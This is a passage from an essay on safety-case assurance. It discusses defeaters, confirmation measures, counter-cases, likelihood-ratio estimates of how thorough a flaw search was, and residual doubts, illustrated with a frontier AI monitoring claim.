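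The usual reply to Leveson is to make people search for reasons to doubt the safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) compares this search for defeaters with the search for hazards in engineering. To help with it, the manifesto recommends confirmation measures, which compare how strongly evidence supports a claim with how strongly it supports the opposite, and calls them a necessary antidote to confirmation bias. It also distinguishes undercutting defeaters, which show that the evidence is too weak for the claim, from rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is false. In the pedestrian example, the use of simulated fog in testing is an undercutting defeater, and a missed pedestrian in real fog is a rebutting defeater.

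*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) proposes writing counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe, and using a confirmation measure that treats a claim and its opposite symmetrically. The assessor then has to consider how well the same evidence would fit an unsafe system, which a biased reader fails to do.

Assessors also need a way to give credit for doubts that developers have answered. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to report how many of the known doubts, or defeaters, the developer has resolved, such as eight out of ten. The count shows progress but not how much confidence should rise with each answer. It also ignores how hard anyone looked for doubts, and a developer could improve its score by listing and resolving trivial ones.

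The likelihood ratio, L, suggests a better measure, which is how often a search would find a serious flaw if there were one. Suppose an assessor is 50 per cent confident that a case has no serious flaw, and an independent team looks for one and finds none. If the team would have found a real flaw 60 per cent of the time, L is 1 / 0.4, or 2.5, and her confidence should rise to 71 per cent. If the search was cursory and would have found only 10 per cent of flaws, her confidence should rise to just 53 per cent. A developer could estimate these percentages by planting flaws in some of the cases it gives the team. It could also test whether readable rules help by showing the rules to some searchers and only the test results to others. In the apartment-price experiments, the researchers found their model's errors by reading its formula, so readable monitors may well make flaws easier to find.

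Some doubts remain after the search. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers the claim that monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within one day. A developer may have good evidence that the monitoring detects attacks, but not that it does so in time. One established approach is to set such a doubt aside, weigh the rest of the evidence, and require whoever approves the system to accept the doubt as a residual risk. That is reasonable for a minor doubt. But if attacks can do damage within hours, the time limit is essential. An assessor who weighed only the evidence of detection would then be confident in a weaker claim than the safety case needs.
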